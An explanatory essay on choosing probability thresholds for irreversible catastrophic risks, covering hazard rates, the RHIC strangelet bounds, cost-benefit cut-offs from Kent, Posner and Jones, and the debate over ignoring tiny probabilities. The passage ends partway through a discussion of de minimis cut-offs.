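# Setting precautionary thresholds for unlikely, irreversible risks that grow over time

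## What a precautionary threshold is and what its number measures

A precautionary threshold is a probability of catastrophe, set in advance, above which the people responsible for an activity must stop it, change it or give a special justification for continuing. Engineers and regulators use such numbers for aircraft and nuclear reactors, where a serious accident is very unlikely but very bad. Choosing a threshold is harder when the accident has never happened, would be irreversible and becomes more likely every year. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, supplies most of the tools for this problem.

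In an invented example, a company makes a new material in batches, and each batch has a tiny chance of starting a reaction that would spread around the planet and kill everyone. In its first year the plant makes 1,000 batches, and the chance of catastrophe that year is one in a trillion (10^−12). The company doubles its output every year, so the yearly chance also doubles. The government proposes a threshold of one in a billion (10^−9) per year. The first year's risk is a thousandth of that threshold. Ten doublings multiply the risk by 1,024, so the plant crosses the threshold in year eleven.

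### The quantities behind the number

The figure "one in a trillion" is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a well-informed person should expect the event, given the evidence. It can't come from counting accidents, because there have been none. Suppose the company's chemists think there is a 50% chance that the reaction is physically impossible, and a two-in-a-trillion chance per year that it happens if it is possible. Their degree of belief that it will happen in a given year is then ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 × 10^−12, or one in a trillion. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, contrasts this with probability as a frequency or tendency in the world, and notes that people rarely know a probability exactly outside textbook cases with fair dice and coins.

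The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency NIST, compares it to a car's speedometer, which shows 45 miles per hour at one instant and may show a different speed at the next. The plant's hazard rate is one trillionth per year in year one, two trillionths in year two and 512 trillionths in year ten.

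Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in a whole period. It equals 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the period and e is about 2.718. The formula keeps the chance below 1 however large H is. For example, an H of 1 gives a 63 percent chance. When H is very small, the chance is almost equal to H. Over the plant's first ten years, H is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 trillionths, so the cumulative risk is slightly more than one in a billion, even though none of those years reaches the annual threshold.

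An irreversible catastrophe is a loss that no later action can undo and that may also end the chance to learn from it. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) also counts a loss as irreversible if the world could recover only after thousands of years, which is too long to be of use to anyone. Irreversibility changes what an annual rate means. A machine that breaks down at a rate of 0.02 per year, and that engineers always repair, will break down twice in a century on average. An irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, and at the same rate it has a chance of 1 − e^(−2), or 86 percent, of happening within the century. NIST reserves the term "hazard rate" for things that fail once and that nobody repairs.

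Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. With eight billion people alive, the plant's expected loss in year one is 8,000,000,000 × 10^−12, or 0.008 deaths. Many risk analysts call this product "the risk", a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. A machine with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of killing eight people also has an expected loss of 0.008 deaths, but if it fails, everyone else survives and investigators can find the fault. This is a reason to set the threshold on the probability of one particular kind of damage and to treat expected loss as a separate quantity.

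### Where the number fits in the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, common in environmental law, is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before science has fully proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the two best-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, goes further. Under it, precautionary measures "should be taken", and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

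Both texts follow the three-part structure that Carter and Peterson describe in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*: a damage condition, an evidence condition, and a remedy that follows when the damage is bad enough and the evidence good enough. For the plant, the damage is the death of everyone and the remedy is to stop, change or justify production. The evidence condition is usually vague. Writers have used words such as "possible", "suspected" or, in a version that Boyer-Kassem examines, "not negligibly unlikely". A numerical threshold replaces those words with "more probable than one in a billion per year". Two inspectors who agree on the estimate must then reach the same verdict, which the word "suspected" does not guarantee.

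A numerical threshold doesn't need a precise prediction. Carter and Peterson note that the limit can be a subjective probability assessed by experts, who then need only establish whether the risk is above or below it. This addresses a possible objection to using a number. Boyer-Kassem reports a general view that the precautionary principle does not apply at all where people can make precise quantitative predictions, which would seem to make a numerical threshold useless.

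Suppose an expert puts a risk at one in a billion but is only 1 percent confident in that figure. Carter and Peterson argue that it would be ridiculous to dismiss such a risk as negligible, so a threshold also needs a standard for how sure people must be of the estimate. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.01 × 10^−9 = 10^−11, so the less sure the expert is, the safer the activity looks, which is backwards. With two separate cut-offs, a far smaller risk can fail the test because confidence in it is slightly too low. Carter and Peterson leave this as a dilemma, but the multiplication half looks weaker than they suggest, because the product leaves out the other 99 percent of the expert's belief, in which the risk is something else. If the risk is one in a million in those cases, the average over all cases is also about one in a million. A degree of belief ought to be that average, which is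 the figure to compare with the threshold.

Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a fixed evidential cut-off does not stop the principle from contradicting itself, because the remedy may be dangerous too. If the plant's material went into a system for deflecting asteroids, and closing the plant would add two in a billion per year to the chance of a fatal impact, the rule would prohibit both running the plant and closing it. Steel thinks the solution lies in proportionality, meaning a response that fits the size of the danger, though he says the idea needs more work. Crossing a threshold therefore cannot always mean a ban. Somebody has to compare the alternatives, which the option of a special justification allows.

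### Forbidding, looking closer and ignoring

People use thresholds to forbid an activity, to trigger a closer look at it, or to let everyone ignore a risk. British inspectors of chemical sites have had to distinguish these uses. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular that the Health and Safety Executive has since withdrawn, an operator with an "intolerable" risk had to reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the band below, the operator had to show in detail that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable, and the analysis had to be deeper the closer the risk was to the intolerable line. Risks in the lowest band, "broadly acceptable", called only for established good practice. For accidents that could kill many people at once, the circular assumed that the upper boundary was 100 times the lower one.

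The same gap below the plant's threshold would put the lower boundary at one in 100 billion per year. The plant would pass that boundary in year five, six years before it reached the level at which production is forbidden. If the government had only the upper threshold and treated any risk below it as safe to ignore, nobody would monitor the plant during those years or notice the risk doubling.

A limit on what people may do therefore differs from a negligibility cut-off, a probability below which they disregard a risk altogether. Even HSE's lowest band was not a true negligibility cut-off, since operators in that band were still supposed to consider obvious and cheap safety measures. Graham (1995) found that US agencies still differed, among themselves and internally, over what level of cancer risk was insignificant.

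Whether a probability is low enough to ignore also depends on the stakes. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, until somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. His evidence has not changed, but he should now take seriously a doubt he could reasonably dismiss before. Similarly, a cut-off that suits a minor injury does not justify ignoring the same probability of human extinction.

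### One in a billion per what?

A probability without a unit is useless as a limit. Aviation's well-known limit of one in a billion covers only a short period, a single flight-hour. The table converts four versions of "one in a billion" for a plant that runs day and night at a constant 1,000 batches a year. Its last column gives the chance that at least one of 1,000 such plants causes the catastrophe within a century, assuming they fail independently.

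| One in a billion per… | Chance per year | Chance per century | Chance per century, 1,000 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 percent |
| hour | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 1,140 | 58 percent |
| year | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| century | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

So the same four words can describe anything from a remote possibility to something more likely than not. The proposed threshold of one in a billion per year is about one in nine trillion per hour.

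The choice of unit also determines whether a limit accounts for growth. Each of the plant's batches carries a constant one-in-a-quadrillion (10^−15) chance of catastrophe, so the total risk grows only because the number of batches does. If the government had set its limit at one in a billion per batch, the plant could have kept doubling its output forever without exceeding it. In year eleven, the plant makes just over a million batches. If each carried the full permitted risk, the chance of catastrophe that year would be about one in 1,000. A limit per plant has a similar flaw, since a company can comply by building more plants.

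Adding up small chances, as the table does, is fairly safe, because if the plants share a fault, their failures will tend to coincide, which makes it less likely that at least one of them fails. People go wrong when they multiply small chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. One fire, or one maintenance mistake repeated on each valve, can disable all three, so the chance that they fail together can be higher than the one in a billion that multiplying gives.

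The unit in which a risk is stated also changes how people respond to it. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million in the United States ended in a fatal accident. A person who makes 800 trips a year for 50 years makes 40,000 trips, and the chance of a fatal one is 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000, or about 1 percent. They showed one group of volunteers the single-trip figures and another the lifetime figures. In the single-trip group, 4 of 41 people (about 10 percent) expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39 percent of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for compulsory protection was 54 percent in the single-trip group and 78 percent in the lifetime group.

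The volunteers were mostly students and reported only their intentions, and each set of figures came with a short argument for the matching conclusion, so the effect can't be attributed to the unit alone. Still, Slovic and colleagues plausibly explain why drivers and safety officials misunderstand each other. A driver thinks about the current trip, while an official thinks about the whole population's trips. Americans were making about 163 billion trips a year, which at a risk of one death per 3.5 million trips comes to about 47,000 fatal trips.

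### Two ways for a stated risk to rise

A published risk figure can rise because the danger has grown, or because people have learned that it was larger all along. The danger grows when machines wear out, because their failure rate climbs as materials degrade. Car air bags are a case of revised belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers tested them with crash dummies of many body weights before the bags went into cars in large numbers around 1990, but the bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, most of them minor. The hazard had been there from the start. An estimate can also fall while the danger stays the same. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is in no danger of being poisoned by one, and her estimate of the risk will fall when she looks it up.

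In the plant's fifth year, the stated risk is 16 in a trillion. Suppose it then jumps a hundredfold to 1.6 in a billion, which is over the threshold. If output rose a hundredfold, the earlier years were as safe as everyone thought, and cutting production back restores the old risk. If instead the chemists have discovered that every batch was always a hundred times as dangerous as they believed, the first four years carried a cumulative risk of 1.5 in a billion, when people thought they were accepting 15 in a trillion. Going back to the output of year one would still leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion per year, a hundred times the original figure. The same number crosses the threshold in both cases, so whoever publishes it also needs to give the reason for the change.

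The company can forecast real growth in the risk from its production plans, because the yearly doubling comes from the plant's extra batches. But it cannot, without contradicting itself, expect research to raise its estimate on average. Suppose a study has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the risk is ten in a trillion and a nine-in-ten chance of showing that it is zero. The average of those results is one in a trillion, so that should be the company's estimate before the study begins. If it expected a higher average, it would already have grounds to raise its estimate.

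## Deriving a cut-off from what is gained and what could be lost

The government in the plant example chose one in a billion without giving a reason. One way to derive a threshold is to work out how much risk the activity's benefits would justify. If a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of L, an activity with a benefit of B is worth the risk only if the expected loss, p × L, is smaller than B. This break-even rule sets the highest acceptable probability at B ÷ L.

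With eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of one in a billion of killing everyone amounts to eight expected deaths a year. An activity with that risk breaks even if its yearly benefit is worth eight lives. One that saved 800 lives a year would justify a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, and one that saved a single life a year would justify only 1 in 8 billion.

Most activities produce goods or knowledge, so to compare their benefits with possible deaths, economists convert lives into money using the "value of a statistical life". If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives about that figure for a 40-year-old American. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-billion annual risk of death for everyone on Earth costs $80 million a year, or one cent per person.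 Poorer people can afford to pay less for safety, so a worldwide value per life would be lower and the cut-off higher.

The benefit and the loss have to cover the same period. Posner (2006) argues in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that the yearly cost of protecting a coast from tsunamis should be compared with the yearly expected damage, not the total.

Like a per-batch limit, the rule does not cap the plant's total risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, a batch's 10^−15 chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $80, so production can keep growing as long as each batch brings more than $80 in benefits.

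Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, may have used a cut-off of this kind. According to a 1959 interview, he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. That was about 7,000 expected deaths at the world's population then, which he presumably thought the war justified. He reportedly also said that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the project's analysis, and the physicist Hans Bethe told him that Compton had probably made the figure up.

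### The Brookhaven bounds

Kent's main subject was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started up, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, though a positively charged one would be harmless. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a growing strangelet might consume the planet and leave a ball about 100 metres in radius. Physicists thought this very unlikely, because strange matter would have to be stable, the strangelet would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to produce it.

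Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger, while Dar and colleagues, at the European laboratory CERN, made their own assessment. Both groups looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimated that about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei had happened on its surface at energies above those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. They allowed for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest, which reduced the useful number to 10^22. RHIC was to make 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, so the estimated risk was below 2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^22, or 2 × 10^−11.

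That figure assumes that iron makes strangelets as readily as gold and that collisions at the lower energies are relevant. Without those assumptions, far fewer lunar collisions are relevant and the bound weakens. Dar and colleagues preferred a different test, because a strangelet made on the Moon might be moving too fast to survive. They considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space, which could produce a slow strangelet that drifts into a newly forming star and later destroys it in something like a supernova. From the observed rate of supernovas, they inferred a chance below 10^−19 per collision.

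The table gives the resulting risk bounds for ten years of running. The last column shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people alive at the time.

| Evidence and assumption | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10^−11 | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energies | 10^−5 | 60,000 |
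| Moon: gold on iron, RHIC energies | none | no limit |
| Supernovas: fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^−8 | 120 |
| Supernovas: slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^−6 | 12,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent showed that this was wrong. If the risk were as high as the bound allows, the collider would produce one dangerous strangelet every 500 million years on average, so a run of that length would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

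The Brookhaven reviewers had made a similar mistake. In their first version, some of the bounds were ten times weaker than in the table, and they wrote that bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at the cause. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have met at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly not have survived. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have met one on average and would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. To exclude a risk with 95 percent confidence, the expected number of lunar disasters has to be about three, which makes every lunar bound three times weaker.

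After Kent's criticism, the reviewers improved their calculation and removed the reassuring phrases. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that they would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable, and that their case rested on physical theory. Kent did not dispute the theory, but he objected that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and that Brookhaven's website still linked to it in April 2003. He wanted people, including experts with no stake in the result, to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed an experiment.

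### Kent's three limits

A risk bound says only that the danger is no greater than some figure, and the true risk from RHIC may well be zero. Kent's test for a bound is to ask whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was exactly that high. If they would not, the bound needs support from other arguments. (How far such arguments can themselves be trusted is a separate problem. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent calls even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the world is at stake.)

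He then derives three limits, each much stricter than the one before. The first is based on expected deaths. An experiment certain to kill one person would not have a negligible effect on safety. With six billion people alive, a catastrophe has an expected toll of one death when its probability is about 1.6 in 10 billion, so a negligible risk has to be well below that. Most published bounds fail to meet this limit by a wide margin. The most optimistic lunar bound comes closest, but Kent says it fails too, unless people regard a one-in-eight chance of causing a death as negligible.

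Kent assumes that people are averse to risk and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. From this he concludes that a gamble with an expected toll of 120 deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He points out that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would have put the acceptable number at about ten or fewer. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but he gave no other way to account for the size of the disaster.

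The second limit comes from British policy on radioactive waste. The country's radiation protection board wanted operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million. Kent assumes a typical accident would kill about five people, so the policy allows about five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing by the world population of six billion gives a limit of roughly 10^−15 per year.

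For the third limit, Kent counts the people who would never be born. He assumes that about 10^10 people are alive at any time, that each lives for 100 years, and that humanity lasts for the Earth's remaining billion years. That gives 10^10 × 10^9 ÷ 100, or 10^17 lives, which is ten million times the present population. Dividing the second limit by ten million gives 10^−22 per year.

### Testing the steps

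The argument from risk aversion works well for money, because a person is hurt more by losing her last $1,000 than by losing her first. The argument is less obvious for lives. If every life matters equally, 1,000 deaths are 1,000 times as bad as one, so aversion to large disasters needs a separate defence. One defence is that a society can recover from scattered deaths but not from extinction. If that made each death in a global catastrophe count as ten ordinary deaths, the cut-off would fall by a factor of ten.

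Kent's example of 120 certain deaths also raises the issue of fairness. People may object to it because 120 victims would die for physics research that benefits everyone else. A risk that falls equally on everybody is not unfair in this way, so someone could consistently reject the certain deaths and accept the risk.

The second limit has a more serious problem, which is that the British figures restrict the risk to each person in the most exposed group, and that group may contain a few people or a few hundred. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would expose each person on Earth to the same risk at which the policy lets operators stop reducing it further. Kent reaches 10^−15 only by reading the policy as a limit on total expected deaths. He also uses the stricter of two figures, rather than the board's absolute limit of 1 in 100,000.

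Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, makes a comparison like Kent's using American agencies. Regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy started RHIC when the risk, under one model, was known only to be below 1 in 10,000. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean more than 700,000 expected deaths for the population of 2016. This is good evidence that governments are inconsistent, but it does not show which standard is right.

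The third limit depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If other dangers carry a total extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected future is only 10,000 years long and contains 10^12 lives. The cut-off then falls by a factor of 100 instead of ten million. But uncertainty about humanity's future supports Kent's lower cut-off, because even a 1 percent chance of surviving for the full billion years is worth 10^15 lives. Discounting has a larger effect. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the year before, the whole future is worth about 100 years of the present, or 10^10 lives, and Kent's factor of ten million disappears.

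It's also controversial whether the absence of future people is a loss at all. Kent supports his view with the radiation board's rule that future generations deserve at least as much protection as the present one. But that rule covers how to protect people who will exist, not whether they should exist. He concedes that it is hard to say who bears the loss, and asks instead whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Anyone who says yes must value the future for its own sake. The Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics objects that if human survival is so valuable, it would tend to overshadow any concern for individuals. On Kent's numbers, reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten million would be as good as saving the life of everyone now alive.

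The strongest objection to the two stricter limits is that they leave out benefits. Kent replies that his first limit already includes them, because people would refuse 120 certain deaths even after considering what RHIC might discover. He adds that benefits can justify a risk but cannot show that it is negligible. Both replies are sound, but neither justifies the two stricter limits. At $10 million a life, a yearly risk of 10^−15 of killing six billion people has an expected cost of about $60 a year. By the break-even rule, any experiment worth more than that would justify a larger risk.

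Future people belong on both sides of the comparison, so counting their lives does not help either. If RHIC's discoveries had a 10^−20 chance per year of preventing some other extinction, that would outweigh a risk of 10^−22 a hundred times over. Kent acknowledges that science may bring unforeseen benefits of this kind, as well as unforeseen harms. Nobody can estimate either to twenty decimal places, so 10^−22 is better understood as a demand for near-certainty than as the result of weighing gains against losses.

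Some people told Kent that such strict limits would halt progress. He answered that nobody had tried to meet them, and that more theoretical work and cautious early experiments could have made RHIC's bounds much stronger. That is a good reason to do more research before starting, but a less convincing defence of the limits, since he gives no example of an experiment that meets them. He also rejects the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids.

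### Putting a price on extinction

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner weighed benefits as well as risks. A hostile review in Mises Daily reports that he valued human extinction at $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the six billion people then alive. The usual American value is $10 million a life, a hundred times higher. A Harvard Crimson article on the book mentions 600 expected deaths from RHIC within a decade. That loss would be $60 million at Posner's value and $6 billion at the usual one, so whether RHIC's benefits exceed its risks could depend solely on the value placed on a life.

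Posner argues for using low prices because people have such difficulty grasping minuscule probabilities that they would demand "zero compensation" for bearing them, as The Harvard Crimson quotes him. But a failure to grasp a number is a poor guide to what people value. Slovic and colleagues' volunteers gave different answers about seat belts when they saw the same risk stated over a lifetime. The newspaper also quotes the physicist Gary Feldman, who thought the strangelet risk was too close to zero for such an analysis to be helpful. He disagrees with Posner about p, and the break-even rule works for any value of p.

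*Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) reports that Posner cited a yearly bound of 1 in 5 million, which matches the slow-destruction case in the table above. Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that created an "undue risk to human survival". Without a number, "undue" is as vague as the wording of the precautionary principle. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) agrees that the risks in Posner's book deserved more attention, but finds the cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied.

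Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. His example is artificial intelligence, but the mathematics applies to any technology that offers this trade. Suppose that each year of using it adds a fraction g to everyone's consumption and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at $250,000, about six times yearly consumption of $40,000. Using the technology for another year is worthwhile if δ × 6 is less than g. This is the same break-even rule without the population term, because everyone who bears the risk also receives the benefit. By this test, a technology that made everyone 0.1 percent richer forever would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 1 in 6,000.

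For larger gains, the cut-off depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, with no upper limit. Jones also uses curves that level off. In one, an average American life today scores 6, death scores 0 and infinite wealth scores only 7. Risking 6 points to gain 1 breaks even when the probability of death is one in seven, or 14 percent. Jones's figure is 7.1 percent, because ordinary growth would have delivered part of the gain anyway.

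The next table shows the highest single extinction risk he finds worth taking. Without the technology, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. A higher γ means a more sharply curved utility function.

| Curvature | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
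| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives have such a large effect because they do not lose value the way extra consumption does. They can also reverse the effect of giving more weight to future people, which makes the cut-off stricter in Kent's calculation. In the case of infinite consumption, discounting the future less pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if the technology only makes people richer. If the technology also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer.

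These percentages are not recommendations. Jones says that the yearly risks he tried in a simpler version of the model were made up. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and he leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. His results differ greatly from Kent's, mainly because he assumes an enormous benefit for everyone, while Kent's stricter limits don't include any benefit.

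### When there is more than one catastrophe

The break-even rule treats a risk as if it were the only one. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows why this can fail when the costs are large. In its example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless prevented. People would give up 40 percent of their present and future consumption to prevent either one, but only 60 percent to prevent both. If prevention costs 35 percent for each, each project looks worthwhile by itself, yet the best choice is to prevent exactly one, because people who have already given up 35 percent of their consumption find it harder to give up more.

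The other disaster also raises the value of preventing the first. If there were only one, people would give up 33 percent to prevent it. With a second disaster ahead, they expect to be poorer, so whatever they can save matters more. Extinction risks can work the opposite way. If something else is likely to end humanity soon, there is less future for a new extinction risk to destroy, so its break-even cut-off rises. A regulator setting limits for several large risks therefore has to consider them together. The plant alone is too small a part of the world economy to raise the problem of cost.

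The rule breaks down if L is infinite, because B ÷ L is then zero. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a result of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He assumed that the probability of extreme damage has a "fat tail", which means it falls only slowly as the damage gets worse, and that the harm to people grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks, so society should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid the risk. William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck both objected that the infinity comes from these special assumptions and disappears if there is a limit to how much a little extra consumption can matter to a very poor person. Weitzman himself thought a realistic analysis would need some such limit, but he warned that the answer would depend heavily on where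 people set it. For extinction, placing a finite value on life is enough to avoid the problem. An infinite loss would be useless for setting a threshold anyway, because it would rule out every option with any chance of catastrophe, including doing nothing.

### How far each assumption moves the cut-off

The last table is based on a benefit worth eight lives, or $80 million, per year and a world population of eight billion, except in the rows for Kent and Jones, which use their own figures. Jones's cut-offs apply to a single gamble rather than a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

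| Assumption | Cut-off | Orders of magnitude from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit worth eight lives a year | 10^−9 | 0 |
| Benefit worth one life a year | 1.25 × 10^−10 | 0.9 stricter |
| $80 million benefit, with lives at $100,000 each | 10^−7 | 2 looser |
| Each death in a global catastrophe counts as ten | 10^−10 | 1 stricter |
| Future lives count, discounted by 1 percent a year | about 10^−9 | about 0 |
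| Future lives count, but other dangers limit them to 10^12 | 8 × 10^−12 | 2 stricter |
| 10^17 future lives count in full | 8 × 10^−17 | 7 stricter |
| Radioactive waste policy, present lives only (Kent) | 10^−15 | 6 stricter |
| Radioactive waste policy and 10^17 future lives (Kent) | 10^−22 | 13 stricter |
| Growth of 10 percent a year, γ = 3 (Jones) | 1.9% | 7.3 looser |
| Growth of 10 percent a year, γ = 1.01 (Jones) | 35% | 8.5 looser |

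## Whether some probabilities are small enough to ignore

Under the break-even rule, a chance of one in 10^20 can settle a decision if the possible loss is large enough, but people don't usually think that way. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) imagines that he is cooking and finds he lacks an ingredient. In deciding whether to drive to the shops, he might consider the effort and whether they are open, but probably not the chance of causing a fatal accident on the way. He thinks an accident is possible but too unlikely to bother with. A negligibility cut-off makes this habit a rule by setting a probability below which risks are ignored.

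Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine does so much good, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. Someone who applies a negligibility cut-off excludes the risk before comparing costs and benefits.

### Why people want a cut-off

The simplest reason to ignore some small probabilities is limited attention. A regulator who wants to know how a chemical causes cancer could draw infinitely many curves relating the dose to the number of cases. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, notes that even an analyst who assigns probabilities to theories has to leave out the least likely ones, because nobody can consider them all.

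A cut-off also addresses the charge that precaution forbids everything. Sweden's national fishermen's association, for example, complained that the precautionary principle would rule out fishing altogether. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) discuss an invented food colouring that gives each consumer a 1-in-10^19 chance of cancer over a 70-year life. If all eight billion people ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than one in a billion, yet a strict reading of the principle would still require a ban. Sandin and colleagues suggest that supporters of precaution first discard every risk below some cut-off, then apply the principle to the rest.

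The third reason is protection against far-fetched claims. In Smith's version of a puzzle known as "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if he refuses. Smith doesn't believe him but can't rule it out. If the chance that the threat is real is one in a billion and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet causes several deaths in expectation. Assigning a lower probability doesn't help for long, since the stranger can always threaten something worse. Smith concedes that defenders of expected utility have possible replies. One is that giving in may encourage more threats. But he thinks it must be rational to keep the wallet, however bad the threatened war would be.

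Smith shows how to build a cut-off into decision theory. The decision-maker deletes every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and then calculates expected utility as usual. If the cut-off is one in 100 billion per year, the decision-maker leaves the plant's catastrophe out of the first year's calculation, and the plant looks as safe as one that could never cause a catastrophe.

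### Cut-offs in American regulation

Adler found cut-offs throughout American regulation. He defines a cut-off broadly, as any procedure in which officials check whether a probability is below some low level and let the answer affect their decision. The table gives some of his examples, with the probabilities converted to a 70-year life.

| Field | Cut-off | Chance over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-causing air pollutants | 1 in a million per lifetime, for the most exposed person | 1 in a million |
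| Cancer-causing food additives | 1 in a million per lifetime, for a consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in a million |
| Nuclear reactors | 1 in 2 million per year of prompt death, for an average person nearby | 1 in 29,000 |
| Cancer-causing chemicals at work | well below 1 in 1,000 over a working life | well below 1 in 1,000 |
| Earthquakes that building codes disregard | 1 in 475 per year | 14 percent |
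| Floods that many levees are not built to withstand | 1 in 100 per year | about 50 percent |

The last two rows give the chance of an extreme event rather than a death, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Still, it is odd to call a flood negligible when a lifelong resident has an even chance of seeing it. None of these figures was meant for a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Adler argues that an ideally rational and conscientious official would not use a probability cut-off. If an event has probability p, the expected value of a policy is p × (its value if the event happens) + (1 − p) × (its value if the event does not happen). Making the event ten times less likely makes its weight ten times smaller, but the weight never suddenly drops to zero. He thinks moral theories based on health or rights give cut-offs no better support. Real officials have limited time, which may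 justify some cut-offs as shortcuts, but Adler finds that nobody has a good method for telling which shortcuts are worth the mistakes they cause.

It is also hard to say where the line should go. Lundgren and Stefánsson review several proposals that the philosopher Martin Peterson rejected. One is to ignore any artificial risk no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but natural risks, such as that from radioactive radon gas, can be serious. Another is to ignore harm that scientists could never detect. Suppose a substance adds half a percentage point to people's risk of death. If the risk was previously about zero, investigators can identify the victims. If it was already 10 percent, the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from random variation, although the substance kills just as many people. Peterson thought the limit was vague, with some risks clearly negligible, others clearly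 not, and no sharp line between them.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is a dilemma. They observe that a sensible cut-off has to depend on how many people are at risk. Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of 10^−12 is negligible, but in a world of 10^20 people, it would mean 100 million expected deaths. But if the cut-off depends on the number of people, whether a risk is negligible depends on which group the decision-maker considers.

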